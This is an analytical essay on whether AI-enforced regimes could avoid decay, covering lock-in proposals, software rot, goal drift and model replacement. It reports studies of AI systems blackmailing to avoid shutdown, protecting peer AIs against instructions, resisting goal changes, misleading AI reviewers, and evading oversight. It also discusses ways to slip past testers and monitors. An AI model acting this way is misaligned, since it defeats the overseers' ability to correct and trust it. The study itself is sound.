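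An AI system that starts out loyal may not stay loyal. Error correction protects its stored digits, but the system has to learn as it works, and learning changes it. If its goals were stored separately from its knowledge, it could learn new facts without changing those goals. But human values seem to be spread across habits, intuitions and patterns of thought, and if AI systems work the same way, new experiences might occasionally shift their goals.

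The main remedy is to reset the AI system. An engineer can delete the working copy and start again from the version that passed its tests, whereas nobody can quickly undo the effect of twenty years of flattery on a human judge. The regime could do this often for jobs that need little memory. For a major decision, it could start several fresh copies, brief each one differently, and have them compare their conclusions.

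Resetting could make a regime that would otherwise age much more likely to last. The imaginary regime whose hazard climbs from 0.1% to 1% over 200 years has about one chance in 9,000 of lasting a thousand years. If a reset every year returned the hazard to 0.1%, the hazard would average about 0.102%, and the chance of lasting a thousand years would be about 36%. But that is true only if every cause of the rise is in the systems that the regime resets.

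A fresh copy might also pick up its predecessor's habits from the files. In *Inherited Goal Drift*, Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026) told AI models to maximize the profits of a fictional hedge fund, then put them under pressure to cut emissions instead. Over 30 rounds, every model except the older GPT-4o-mini stuck to the goal almost perfectly. But when other models took over from GPT-4o-mini and could see its record of drifting, several continued in the same direction. Only GPT-5.1 resisted consistently across the experiments. These models date from 2024 and 2025, and newer ones may do better. Still, a regime that resets its enforcers has to tell them something about what has happened since their last test, and that account could pass on the drift.

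Between resets, AI systems would check one another. One system might spend months on an engineering problem while a copy that had spent far less time on it, and so had less chance to change, approved each new design. Testers could also simulate a crisis, for instance by letting a system discover a plot and seeing whether it reports the plotters. If the testers are at least as capable as the system, they should notice any clue that would give the simulation away.

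But testers cannot fake every situation. A disloyal system could wait for a signal that it can recognize but its testers cannot produce, such as the factors of an enormous number. Finnveden and colleagues would deal with this by supervising systems closely whenever something unprecedented appears, and by using tools that read a system's internal computations. They think it more likely than not that a regime willing to pay for such tools could eventually make them work.

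Checking gets harder when the regime upgrades its systems, because older systems have to judge newer ones. Finnveden and colleagues suggest making each new system only slightly more capable than the last and giving several older ones extra computing time to check it. Small steps make sense because Engels, Baek and colleagues found in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (2025) that weaker systems are less successful at overseeing stronger ones as the gap in ability grows. But loyalty then has to survive a long series of upgrades, and *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) warns that steering behavior across many generations of AI systems would presumably be even harder than steering one. AI developers already use AI to oversee AI. According to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), human operators may therefore struggle to verify the oversight itself.

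### Keeping everyone else from interfering

The third step starts with a regime that already has uncontested military and economic dominance, which in practice means something like a world government. Natural disasters would be a small threat to it. Finnveden and colleagues cite the philosopher Toby Ord's estimate that such disasters have about a 1 in 10,000 chance per century of wiping out humanity or permanently ending civilization. At that rate, about one in a million per year, the regime would have a 37% chance of lasting a million years if it faced no other threats. AI systems should survive disasters better than humans, because they do not catch diseases and could run on nuclear power if an asteroid or a volcano darkened the sky for years. An AI-run government could also rebuild from any surviving site after a smaller disaster that might topple a human government.

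Human enemies are probably the greater danger. At the extreme, the regime could assign each person an AI system that watches them around the clock. In 2022, renting hardware with roughly the computing power of a human brain cost about $10 an hour, or about $88,000 a year for each person watched. That is several times the world's average income, so the plan depends on much cheaper computing or a much richer world, both of which Finnveden and colleagues expect.

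They also doubt that the regime would need to watch everyone so closely. It would mainly have to stop people from building weapons of mass destruction, setting up a rival power, or leaving for parts of space it did not control. They are most uncertain about hacking, because an attack on a centralized system could do worldwide damage that a more divided world would escape.

### How the argument answers the theories of aging

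Finnveden and colleagues give four reasons why past states were unstable: foreign intervention, the aging and death of people, technological or social changes that favor new values, and internal rebellion. These overlap with only some of the five theories of regime aging.

They argue that a regime run by AI would not have to go through a dangerous succession, because AI systems do not grow old and an assassin cannot kill one that has copies all over the world. They leave open how much rulers' deaths have mattered in the past, citing both Caplan, who thought the effect was large, and Sandberg, who estimated a much smaller one. Their argument works best if the AI systems make the decisions themselves, since a human ruler who only commanded them would still need an heir or a cure for aging.

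The argument is most persuasive about fading belief, which endangers a regime mainly when it spreads to soldiers and police. Finnveden and colleagues distinguish two kinds of rebellion. Loyal AI systems would rule out those that a regime's essential supporters start or tolerate, and overwhelming force would rule out those that would otherwise succeed despite the supporters' resistance. In Kuran's model, nine out of ten people might still protest, but there would be no police wondering whether their colleagues were about to stand aside.

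A regime could still get into trouble if its goals included obeying its people. Suppose a new communication technology led most people to want a different government, much as the printing press helped Protestantism spread. A regime that aimed to keep power, do what people want, and leave their opinions alone would have to give up one of those goals.

Finnveden and colleagues' premises suggest that AI-run enforcement would also reduce the dangers of overcrowded elites and bad advice, though they discuss neither. Disappointed candidates for office could still be angry, but they would have no colonels or police chiefs to recruit. Rivals could not bribe an AI adviser that had no use for a reward, so the ruler would not have to choose between competence and loyalty, as rulers do in Egorov and Sonin's model.

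Olson's interest groups do not appear in the argument either. The natural reply is that a system without interests of its own could not join an interest group. A system whose only goal was to serve the regime would behave like an encompassing group that earned the whole national income, so it would refuse any privilege that left the regime worse off. It would also have no reason to hide a steel mill's true capacity, as Soviet managers did. Finnveden and colleagues do note in a footnote that AGI could reduce conflicts of interest between superiors and subordinates. Human lobbies could still form outside the government, though, and they would matter if they could influence the people instructing the AI systems.

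Tainter's theory is harder to answer, because a state can have too many officials even if all of them are perfectly loyal. In the earlier example of a state whose surplus disappears at 150 offices, cutting the upkeep of each office by 90% would move that point only to 195, because benefits start to fall after the 100th office. Being able to close offices would help more. Closing an office staffed by software ruins nobody's career, so an AI-run regime could simplify routinely, whereas the Byzantines did so only after losing most of their tax income.

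But the safeguards themselves add complexity. The plan requires supervisors, testers, repeated votes and stored originals, and a regime that fears drift will always have a reason to add another layer. Finnveden and colleagues argue that a society with AGI could be rich enough to afford all this. That may be true for a very long time, but Tainter gave the same reply about the eastern Roman Empire, and it makes survival depend on wealth.

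### Stagnation as a defense

A regime could also reduce the need to adapt by refusing to change. If some argument kept unsettling its AI systems, the regime could keep them away from it and accept a safe but second-best decision. It could stop investigating philosophical questions. At the extreme, it could halt technological and social progress altogether, so that its systems never faced a situation their makers had not considered.

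Stagnation would leave the AI systems with little to learn, and so with little to cause them to drift. If the regime never built a more capable system, the testers would always be as capable as the systems they tested. Tainter's problem might also ease, since a society with fewer new problems needs fewer new offices. The possibility of stagnation is the main reason Finnveden and colleagues are so confident that a regime could last millions of years on Earth.

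Stagnation would leave a regime vulnerable to its rivals. Japan almost completely suppressed the use of guns while it was isolated, but its government wanted them again after an American fleet arrived in 1853. A stagnant regime would also be limited to the resources it already knew how to use. If it stagnated before mastering space travel, it would eventually die with the Earth, though complex life here probably has another billion years or more.

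### MacAskill's version

In Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), MacAskill describes an AGI-enforced constitution that closely follows Finnveden and colleagues, including the stored copies and the original version that checks later ones. But he thinks a single country could set up such a system within its own borders. The system could last indefinitely if that country came to dominate the world or kept a stable share of power. Keeping a stable share would be easier if technology gave defenders of territory a large advantage over attackers, which he thinks could happen once people settle other star systems.

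MacAskill also imagines Stalin in the 1950s uploading his mind, or training an AGI to imitate him, and then filling the Politburo, the police and the army with copies. He argues that this regime could persist indefinitely without outside interference. But Finnveden and colleagues argue that copies of a human mind could end up in conflict, because each would pursue its own happiness. A Politburo made up entirely of Stalins seems especially prone to this. A newly designed system that cared only about the regime would be safer.

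MacAskill makes a stronger claim about belief than the earlier paper does. He expects most future beings to be AI systems whose preferences their makers can choose, and thinks biological parents may eventually be able to choose their children's preferences too. A regime could then create subjects who sincerely approved of it. If it were certain they would never rebel, it would not need to watch them.

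He describes what he calls lock-in escape velocity, in which a government that can secure its power for ten years may use that time to find a way to secure it for another 20, and then another 40. Finnveden and colleagues likewise say that a regime could start with a few decades of stability and add more later. In both versions, the hazard falls as the regime gets older, which is the opposite of aging.

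However, MacAskill's idea works only if each stage is safer than the one before as well as longer. If every stage carries the same 10% chance of failure, the regime is certain to fall eventually, however long the stages are. If the chance of failure instead halves at every stage, from 10% to 5% to 2.5% and so on, the regime has about an 81% chance of lasting forever.

MacAskill is also more interested in whether values survive than in whether regimes do. If a new group overthrew the founders but kept enforcing their constitution, the founders' values would outlast their regime.

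### Which assumptions carry the weight

If all three steps work, leaders would not die, enforcers would not defect, and a reset would remove any accumulated drift, so the hazard would probably not rise with age. But that alone would not let a regime last for millions of years. It could still fall within a few centuries through bad luck, and at a constant hazard of 0.1% a year, its chance of lasting even 10,000 years is about 1 in 22,000. For a 37% chance of lasting a million years, it would need a hazard a thousand times lower, or one in a million a year. Finnveden and colleagues are therefore claiming much more than an end to aging.

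Perfect storage matters least of the three steps, because it is already close to routine engineering and few regimes have fallen from forgetting what their founders wanted.

Much more depends on the AI systems' loyalty. The answers about interest groups, elites and belief all assume that the systems want nothing for themselves, and the authors are least certain about this step. Resets and checks can be imperfect, but they must remove drift at least as fast as it builds up. If each round leaves some drift behind, the regime will still age, only more slowly. The argument also assumes that the founders can agree on a goal and that none of them keeps a way to change it for private advantage.

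Several of the other safeguards depend on dominance. A dominant regime can ban rival AI systems, put up with slow and expensive systems of its own, and stop adapting when adaptation looks dangerous. A country with powerful neighbors would have none of these advantages, even if its AI enforcers were loyal. It would have to keep upgrading its systems and teaching them new things, which is when they are most likely to drift.

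## The case that an AI-run system would decay as it adapts

A regime that has to keep up with its rivals must keep changing the systems that enforce its rules. The economist Robin Hanson argues that each time a complex system adapts to new conditions, its parts become more dependent on one another and the next adaptation becomes harder. He calls this rot, and he does not think immortality prevents it.

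### How adaptation causes rot

Hanson argues on his blog, Overcoming Bias, that in most complex systems the chance of death rises with time because the system decays. An owner can keep a car running almost indefinitely by replacing worn parts, since a new gearbox doesn't require a new steering wheel. But one part of a firm, legal code or large program can rarely be replaced without changing others.

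Software is his clearest case. In Overcoming Bias' *Will World Government Rot?*, he describes how new features, new hardware and new customers push programmers into haphazard changes, which tie together parts that used to be separate. Suppose that k other parts depend on each part of a large program, and that changing a part has a 10% chance of forcing a change in each of its dependents. One change then leads to an average of

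1 / (1 − 0.1k)

changes, counting itself. With five dependents per part the average is two, with eight it is five, and with nine it is ten. At ten the formula breaks down, because each change sets off at least one more on average. Tainter's overgrown states could not pay for their upkeep, whereas a program in this condition may be cheap to run and still be nearly impossible to alter. A regime that depended on it would be safe until a crisis called for new rules within a month.

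Hanson sees the same process in law, where codes grow more tangled until a ruler simplifies them. Justinian did this for Roman law in the sixth century and remained emperor, so a regime can apparently reverse this kind of decay and survive. Hanson also cites the rise and fall of empires, including the finding by Scheffer and colleagues that states become more likely to end as they age, though that result could arise because short-lived states are missing from the data.

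Hanson finds one clear exception, in biology. If every species lost some of its ability to adapt with each change, life would have run out of adaptability long ago. Specialized species do go extinct more easily, but generalist species have kept adapting for eons, even though individual animals age and die. His best guess is that preventing rot takes a lot of resources, and that today's species descend from the ones that kept devoting resources to it while the others died out. If he is right, a regime without competitors could neglect prevention for a long time before it suffered the consequences.

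### Hanson's reply to MacAskill

Hanson applied the argument to AI in *MacAskill on Value Lock-In*, an Overcoming Bias review of MacAskill's book *What We Owe the Future*. The book makes an earlier version of MacAskill's argument about AGI, which relies heavily on AGI being potentially immortal.

Hanson replied that immortality guarantees neither a takeover nor stable values. Until recently, biologists thought individual bacteria were immortal, yet bacteria compete. Firms, cities and nations have no natural life span, but their values often change greatly. Software does not die of old age, but it rots, and its values often change too. He also doubts that an AI system would keep its values in a separate module that learning does not change.

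These replies are stronger against immortality alone than against the fuller plan of Finnveden and colleagues, which relies on stored originals, resets and the suppression of rivals. Hanson has even predicted something like a reset. In *The Age of Em*, a book about a future economy of human minds copied into computers, he guessed that each mind would become fragile after a few centuries of experience, and that a copy of a newly scanned young person would then replace it.

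He leaves open whether keeping a system of government very simple and modular, with few dependencies, would be enough. In the invented program, limiting each part to two dependents would hold the average at 1.25 changes, however large the program grew. But a regime would have to refuse every quick fix that added a dependency, even in an emergency.

### Old software and old firms

Software engineers had noticed this problem by the 1970s, when Meir Lehman began to formulate what became known as Lehman's laws of software evolution after studying the growth of an IBM operating system. One law holds that a program in everyday use must keep changing or become less and less satisfactory. Another holds that its complexity rises as it changes, unless people do extra work to reduce it. This is a weaker claim than Hanson's, because an owner can choose to do that work.

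In 2001 Stephen Eick and colleagues published *Does Code Decay?*, a study of more than fifteen years of changes to the software of a telephone switching system. They judged the evidence of decay mixed but persuasive overall.

Firms fit the argument less well. Hanson says that a firm's chance of dying does not seem to depend on its age, although older firms grow more slowly. Slower growth counts as decay in his sense, but firms with a constant death rate do not age in the sense used for regimes. In the podcast episode *Software Rot & the Economics of Code* (2025), he says that half of the companies in the S&P 500, an index of large American firms, were not on the list 20 years ago. A constant 3.4% yearly chance of dropping out would produce the same turnover, so the figure is not evidence that old firms are more fragile.

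Hanson thinks this turnover keeps society healthy, because new firms replace the ones that rot. It would not help a regime survive, because the regime itself would be replaced.

### Lemire's counterexamples

The computer scientist Daniel Lemire, in *Would an artificial intelligence “grow old”?* (2015), argues that constant updating usually makes software better. He accepts that neglected programs stop working as the computers around them change, but Hanson claims that the updates themselves do the harm. Lemire's main counterexample is Linux, an operating system that Linus Torvalds first wrote for one type of PC and that now runs on phones, routers and supercomputers. More than 14,000 programmers have contributed over 20 million lines to its core, far more than any of them could remember.

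Lemire credits modularity for much of this. If a phone has no sound, the fault is probably in the sound driver, which may have only a few thousand lines of code. Programmers also have testing tools that catch many errors before users do. He proposes testing Hanson's view by checking whether heavily updated programs age faster than rarely updated ones, as they should if updates cause aging. He believes they age more slowly, but he offers examples rather than measurements.

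One of Lemire's readers replied with the example of telephone switches made by the Canadian company Nortel. Almost everything in the switches' software depended on everything else, and programmers would copy an old feature and change the parts they understood. Nortel tried to untangle the code, a task a director compared to changing a truck's wheels while it was moving. Another reader pointed out that changing an interface in Linux was once simple and now affects hundreds of device drivers.

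Hanson answers in *Why Does Software Rot?*, on Overcoming Bias, that Linux grew by adding content while keeping its architecture. He defines content as whatever people can change without disturbing the rest of the system, and architecture as everything else. When a new problem needs a different architecture, people usually have to start from scratch. He thinks this happens far too often to be explained by Lemire's suggestion that young programmers prefer writing new code to reading old code.

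The distinction is useful, but it makes Hanson's claim harder to refute, because he can say that any program that lasts never had to change its architecture. Lemire's examples are also subject to survivorship bias. Linux is famous because it survived, and few people write about the thousands of abandoned programs, much as historians may have overlooked short-lived states.

An AI-run regime's architecture would include its founding goal and the division of power among its systems, while new laws and police methods would mostly be content. If Hanson's reply to Lemire is right, such a regime could age without decaying much, as long as nothing forced it to change its architecture.

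### What happens when AI agents extend their own programs

*SlopCodeBench* (Orlanski, Roy and colleagues, 2026) tested something close to Hanson's process. It gave 15 AI coding agents 36 programming problems, each divided into three to eight stages. In one problem, the agent writes a tool that searches Python files, then adds support for two more languages, then adds searches based on the structure of the code, and so on. At each stage, an agent sees only the new requirements and its own earlier code, so it has to deal with any shortcuts it took.

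They measured what they call structural erosion, which rises as a program's complexity piles up in a few overgrown functions. Each function gets a mass:

mass = complexity × √(lines of code)

Here complexity is the number of independent paths through a function. Erosion is the share of the program's total mass in functions with a complexity above 10. For example, a function with a complexity of 20 and 100 lines has a mass of 20 × √100 = 200. Ten smaller functions, each with a complexity of 4 and 25 lines, have a mass of 4 × √25 = 20 each, or 200 in total. A program made of these eleven functions has an erosion of 50%.

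Erosion rose in 77% of the agents' runs. One agent's main function grew from 38 lines to 240 over eight stages, because the agent kept adding near-identical branches instead of writing a shared helper. The average cost of a stage more than doubled between the first and the last. No agent passed every test on any problem. Instructions to avoid bloated code reduced erosion at the start, but in most cases it then rose about as fast as it did without them.

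Orlanski and colleagues also examined 473 human-written projects, and those results fit Lemire's view much better. Erosion rose in only 53% of the projects, their average level was half that of the agents' code, and the most popular projects were scarcely more eroded than hobby ones. The rates of erosion are hard to compare, because each stage of the agents' work adds a whole feature, while the researchers sampled human changes at irregular intervals. Still, people seem able to maintain a program for years without much erosion, at least in projects that have survived.

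*KI-Agenten schreiben vorhandene Bibliotheksfunktionen neu* (Dobler, 2026) reports that newer agents write better code, but that in 73% to 100% of their solutions they rewrote functions that an existing library already provided. These duplicates make later changes harder, because someone may have to fix the same fault in several places.

The main problem may be mistakes that agents don't notice, though, rather than tangled code. In *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)*, Gupta (2026) gave ten agents chains of 20 requests drawn from real projects. They completed 95% of requests taken one at a time, but only 51% when each request built on the last. Once someone had checked the agents' code, it was nearly as good to build on as human code. The damage came from the unnoticed mistakes. A request that built on one failed about twice as often, and the agents rarely found the mistake later.

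A single outside message that a request had failed, followed by one round of repair, raised completion to 59%. Repaired mistakes did no further harm. Programmers can often supply such a message by running a test, but supplying one would be harder if an enforcement system had wrongly listed a loyal official as a plotter. If nobody challenged the entry, the system might investigate the official's friends next.

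### Rewriting, resetting and standing still

Hanson says that nobody knows how to prevent rot at a reasonable price, and that tidying up a large program only delays the day when its owners discard it. Cheap AI labor would address the cost problem, because a regime could rewrite its administrative software every decade instead of patching it. The regime would still have to keep the old software running during each rewrite and transfer every record and unfinished case without a gap in enforcement.

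Resetting an AI system to its original version would not reset the laws, databases and other programs around it, so the original would become less useful as they changed. An enforcer restored after 300 years would have to work with laws and software that its makers had never seen, so someone would have to adapt it again immediately.

Some readers also doubt that AI models rot as ordinary programs do. One argues in Overcoming Bias' *Can you think of exceptions?* that neural networks are very different from hand-written software and do not seem to rot, partly because the tasks they learn have something in common. But Hanson notes that a system trained in one domain is usually harder to train in a very different one. Even if the reader is right about the model, the ordinary software connected to it could still rot.

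Hanson's theory best supports the reply that an AI-run system could stay unchanged, since a system that never adapts cannot rot from adapting. The few programs whose designers report halting rot are mostly small and simple, run in stable environments, or receive enormous amounts of redesign work. But a regime cannot freeze everything. Pluralistic's *Code is a liability (not an asset)* (2026) describes manufacturers retiring the type of computer that a program runs on, and the year 2000, when dates threatened to stop programs that had worked perfectly until then. A regime that dominated the world could prevent many of these changes, such as new hardware, but not all of them, and it would get little practice in responding to the rest.

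### Holding a goal during a long task

A program whose structure has decayed is hard to change, but an AI enforcer could also change too easily and drift from its goal. In *Technical Report*, Arike and colleagues (2025) gave AI agents a goal and then exposed them to competing ones, in tasks whose text could exceed 100,000 tokens, the word fragments that models read. All the agents drifted more when the task was long, required them to adapt, and put them under pressure. Most of the newer models that Menon and colleagues tested did not drift under similar pressure, unless they took over from a weaker model that had already drifted.

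Menon and colleagues also changed the goal partway through. In one version, agents had to invest in low-emission companies until they reached a set threshold, then return to maximizing profit. When newer models took over from GPT-4o-mini after a long run, most recognized the right goal and put new money into profitable stocks, but failed to sell the low-emission stocks GPT-4o-mini had already bought. This resembles what Hanson describes, because old decisions remained in place after their purpose had gone.

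In another version, the researchers rewrote the agents' instructions to give them the opposite goal. The GPT and Gemini models switched immediately, but the standard versions of Qwen3-235B and Claude Sonnet 4.5 consistently kept pursuing the old one. Founders who wanted their goal to last forever might welcome this persistence, but a later government trying to correct a mistake would not. Results also differed in a simulated emergency room, so none of these models has a tendency to drift that stays the same in every job.

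### Replacing one AI model with the next

Model replacement resembles succession because an old system has to trust a new one with power. The new model may be more capable than the old one that helps to test it, a problem that also arises when a crown prince is stronger than the king. But unlike a monarchy, an AI-run regime can test the successor in thousands of simulations of its rule, hand over power in stages, and keep the old model in storage in case the new one fails.

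But the new model does not inherit the old one's loyalty, so developers have to train loyalty into it again. Repeating the same training may not be enough. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) found that two models with identical alignment training could adopt different values, depending on the documents they had learned from earlier. Later training can also undo earlier training. OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* reports that the effects of such documents tended to disappear after the model was trained to reason through problems. On more realistic tests, it made little difference whether the documents had described well-behaved or badly behaved AI.

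Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, has had better results. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) used fictional dilemmas in which an AI could, for example, blackmail an engineer to avoid shutdown. Training Claude on about 10,000 examples of an AI behaving well in similar dilemmas only cut misbehavior from 22% to 15%. When the examples also included good ethical reasoning, misbehavior fell to about 3%. A much smaller set of conversations, in which Claude advised people about their own dilemmas, worked just as well, though they looked nothing like the test. Some of the benefits of related training on documents and stories survived later training, unlike in OpenAI's experiment.

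Kutasov and colleagues also found that training directly on dilemmas like the test could bring the measured rate close to zero without reducing misbehavior on separate audits. A regime that certified every new enforcer with the same examination could mistake good results for good behavior for a long time. Writing at the same company seven months later, Lindsey (2026) still concludes in *Interpretability team priorities update* that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behavior only in narrow contexts.

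AI may also help with the handover. In Anthropic's *Automated researchers can reliably mitigate alignment failures* (2026), Claude trained other models to do better on public benchmarks for all ten kinds of alignment failure it worked on, such as deception and privacy violations, without making the models less capable. If such methods keep improving, each replacement could be safer than the last. But benchmarks are also a kind of examination, and Kutasov and colleagues' results show that a model can pass one without becoming more trustworthy elsewhere.

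If each replacement carries some risk, a regime can replace its models too often as well as too rarely. Take the imaginary regime whose hazard climbs from 0.1% to 1% over 200 years, and suppose that each replacement returns the hazard to 0.1% but has a chance r of bringing the regime down. With T years between replacements, where T is at most 200, the average yearly hazard is about

0.1% + 0.00225% × T + r/T

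The table gives the chance that the regime lasts 1,000 years.

| Time between replacements | 1% risk each time | 0.1% risk each time |
|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 1 in 64,000 | 13% |
| 5 years | 4% | 27% |
| 20 years | 14% | 22% |
| 100 years | 4% | 4% |
| Never | 1 in 9,000 | 1 in 9,000 |

If each replacement carries a 1% risk, replacing the model every year is worse than never replacing it, and the best interval is about 21 years. At a 0.1% risk, the best interval is about seven years. These numbers are invented, and nobody knows the real risk of a replacement. A regime with strong rivals might not be able to choose the interval, because it would need a new model whenever a rival got a better one.

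### When every copy shares the same flaw

In the earlier example of majority voting, each copy erred 1% of the time, independently of the others. Suppose instead that one error in ten comes from a flaw every copy shares, so that they all give the same wrong answer to one question in a thousand.

| Copies | Wrong results per million, independent errors | Wrong results per million, one error in ten shared |
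|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| 3 | 298 | 1,242 |
| 5 | 10 | 1,007 |
| 7 | 0.3 | 1,000 |

Adding more copies cannot bring the last column below 1,000. Even if only one error in a hundred were shared, the rate could not fall below 100 per million, about 300 times the rate for seven independent copies. Storing copies in distant places does not help either, since every copy has the same flaw.

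If a rare event triggers the shared flaw, every police station and barracks could fail on the same day. Human forces are less uniform, because an argument or bribe that wins over one colonel may not work on the next.

Using several different models instead of copies of one should help a regime to the extent that the models' flaws differ, but each model would need its own tests, stored originals and upgrades. The essay *Returning to ARC* argues that methods for preventing malicious AI behavior will probably break down when people can no longer recognize such behavior even after someone points it out. These failures seem highly correlated across methods, so several layers of protection could fail at about the same level of AI ability.

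Current AI systems are also unreliable judges of one another's work. When Gupta asked coding agents whether code was correct, they were right 53% of the time, barely better than guessing. Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* describes AI systems whose write-ups convinced AI reviewers that unfinished work was done, occasionally even when the reviewers had been told to look for that kind of cheating. When the AI systems arranged their own reviews, they sometimes gave instructions that made the reviewers less critical. The Redwood account is based on one researcher's experience rather than a controlled experiment, but the behavior it describes resembles the collusion between Soviet managers and officials.

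### AI systems that protect one another

The case for AI-run enforcement assumes that systems without interests of their own would not form interest groups. *Peer-Preservation in Frontier Models* gives a reason to doubt this. It tested eight leading AI models in situations where another AI faced shutdown. Nobody asked the models to protect the other AI or told them anything about it beyond their past dealings with it. All eight sometimes protected it anyway, against their instructions, at rates of up to 99%. They did so more often for AI systems that had cooperated with them, but also for some that they identified as uncooperative.

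The researchers are unsure why the models colluded. According to Fortune (2026), they suggest the models may be imitating the protectiveness of people in their training data, or may have a general aversion to harming other agents. Soviet managers covered for one another because each gained from it. If the models were only imitating people, removing self-interest would not remove the collusion.

These were artificial scenarios, and training may reduce the behavior in later models. But a regime that used AI systems to inspect and replace one another would depend on each system to report others and let them be shut down. Some AI systems have also evaded oversight in tests, and newer ones do more of their reasoning without writing it down, which makes misbehavior harder to catch.

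### What short tests can say about centuries

These experiments lasted hours or days. They can show that a weakness exists, which is enough to reject the idea that AI enforcers would be loyal without further effort, but not whether the weakness would build up over centuries faster than a regime could correct it.

A model with a perfect score could still drift over a longer period. Menon and colleagues ran each model ten times for 30 steps, so a model that never drifted completed 300 steps without drifting. Even if every step counts as a separate trial, that result only rules out, with 95% confidence, a drift rate above about 1% per step. At that rate, a system that took one step a day would drift after about 100 days on average.

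Running many copies at once is of limited help. To show with the same confidence that the yearly hazard is below 0.1%, testers would need about 3,000 years of operation without a failure. They could accumulate those years in one year by running 3,000 copies, but every copy would be only a year old. The imaginary aging regime would probably do nearly as well in its first year, because its hazard also starts at 0.1%. And if the copies share a flaw that nothing triggers that year, testing 3,000 of them reveals little more than testing one.

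Testers could instead run a system through simulated centuries, since software can work much faster than people, but they could not include events they had not imagined.

Projecting today's decay forward is no more reliable. In the programs that Orlanski and colleagues studied, erosion averaged 0.68 and rose by about 0.026 per stage. At that rate, it would reach its maximum of 1 after about 12 more stages. The rise must therefore slow at some point, but the experiment ended too early to show where.

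## Whether rulers, rivals and discontent would outlast human enforcers

Even if engineers solved the problems of drift, rot and shared flaws, and AI enforcers followed their instructions exactly, someone would still have to give the instructions, pay for the machines and decide what to do about people who hated the regime. How many of the old political problems remained would depend on who had final authority over the systems.

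### Three arrangements of control

The AI systems might obey one human ruler, or a ruling group such as a party committee or a junta, under rules about how many members must agree to an order. Or an AI system might hold final authority itself, so that no living person could overrule it, as in MacAskill's AGI-enforced constitution.

| | One human ruler | Ruling group | AI system |
|---|---|---|---|
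| Succession | Command falls vacant when the ruler dies | Members can replace one another, but may fight over votes | No human heir, but each new model must be loyal to the goal |
| Suppliers and engineers | Can bargain with the ruler | Can also side with one faction | Can bargain only while the system needs them |
| Information | Subjects and officials hide things | Members may also deceive one another | Subjects still hide things |
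| Belief in the right to rule | Needed from very few people | Members must accept the group's rules | Needed only if the system's goal includes consent |

A commenter in a LessWrong discussion of *AI-enabled coups* argues that anyone who seizes power with AI has to trust the systems and can't easily use humans to control them at the same time. A dictator might therefore lose control of the regime to his own AI systems while he was still alive.

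### Who inherits the command

A ruler could avoid having a successor by directing an AI system to pursue his goals after his death. *Risks of stable totalitarianism*, a profile by the career-advice organization 80,000 Hours, makes much the same argument for this possibility as Finnveden and colleagues. It estimates the chance of a totalitarian regime lasting indefinitely at below 1%, using what it calls a highly simplified calculation.

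If the ruler wants a human heir, AI enforcement removes part of the crown-prince problem, because machines that obey only the ruler would not join the heir's coup. But killing the ruler becomes more rewarding, because the heir gets the whole enforcement apparatus at once, without having to win over generals. The ruler could tell the systems to investigate his death and disinherit an heir who killed him.

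The ruler could also change the heir with a single command, so the elite would have no more reason to trust the succession than it had under kings who kept changing their minds. An AI system could make the choice binding, but only if the ruler gave up the power to alter it, and better technology would not make him less reluctant to do that. Egorov and Sonin observe that dictators avoid creating institutions that limit their freedom of choice, and they call the succession problem nearly unsolvable in a personal dictatorship. Their examples include the aging leaders of Egypt, Libya and Zimbabwe, who for years delegated no power to a successor and whose plans eventually failed.

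A group can replace its members one at a time, so no single death leaves the command vacant. Suppose nine members each hold a key, and each has a 5% chance of being dead or unreachable in an emergency. If an order needs all nine keys, the group will be unable to act in 37% of emergencies. If any five keys are enough, the group will be unable to act in about one emergency in 30,000.

But five members could then order the systems to arrest the other four. In a human army, some regiments might side with those four, and the risk of civil war would give the majority a reason to bargain. With obedient machines, the four would have nothing to bargain with. Losing a vote would therefore be more dangerous, and in Egorov and Sonin's model, that kind of fear leads rulers to prefer loyal but incompetent advisers. Requiring eight votes to remove a member would help, but it would also protect a traitor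 who had one ally among the other members.

If an AI system held final authority, nobody would inherit power, and the danger would instead come when the model is replaced. The founders would also lose the chance to correct a goal they had described badly.

No state has tested any of this. The obvious test would be the death of a ruler whose armed forces were mostly automated, but researchers would need to observe many such deaths to learn much. With human enforcers, about 87% of autocratic regimes were intact the year after a leader's natural death, so even if AI made no difference, ten smooth handovers in a row would happen about a quarter of the time. A few violent struggles over the command codes would be more informative.

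### Whether suppliers and engineers can extract privileges

Chinese firms have benefited from selling surveillance technology to the police. *AI-tocracy* (Beraja, Kao and colleagues, 2023) tracks facial-recognition firms that won their first police contract in a place with recent unrest. Within two years, these firms had produced about ten more software products, a rise of 49%, many of them for commercial customers. The firms also became three times as likely to start exporting.

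Olson's coalitions gain at the expense of everyone else, but Beraja and colleagues found no detectable harm to firms without contracts. So far the arrangement looks more like a subsidy that enlarged an industry than like a cartel. But they suggest that the regime's steady demand for AI may make its promises not to seize these firms' property more credible. That would be a privilege other businesses in China lack.

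A dictator could use the police against suppliers who challenge him. Beraja and colleagues mention that Jack Ma, the founder of the technology company Alibaba, spent months in detention after angering the Communist Party. Their data cover 7,837 facial-recognition firms, so a police department can usually replace one supplier with another. Since March 2022, major Chinese platforms have also had to file details of their recommendation algorithms with the state, as Anastasopoulos and Lian (2026) describe in *The Limits of Authoritarian AI*.

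The suppliers' leverage comes from the cost of leaving them. Suppose a regime pays one company $10 billion a year, and a rival would do the same work for the same price, but moving every record and program would cost $20 billion. Over a ten-year contract, the company can charge almost $12 billion a year before the regime would gain by switching. If the regime adds records and programs until moving would cost $60 billion, the company can charge almost $16 billion a year. This kind of privilege would accumulate as the regime aged, unless AI programmers made switching cheap.

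Suppliers can also restrict what a state does. In 2026 the US Defense Department wanted to use Anthropic's Claude models for "all lawful purposes," but the company refused to allow mass surveillance of Americans or fully autonomous weapons. The department designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk, Anthropic sued, and a judge blocked the designation in August, according to Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026). An appeal looked likely, and a second case was pending. The company could hold out partly because it could challenge the government in court, which a supplier to a dictatorship usually could not do.

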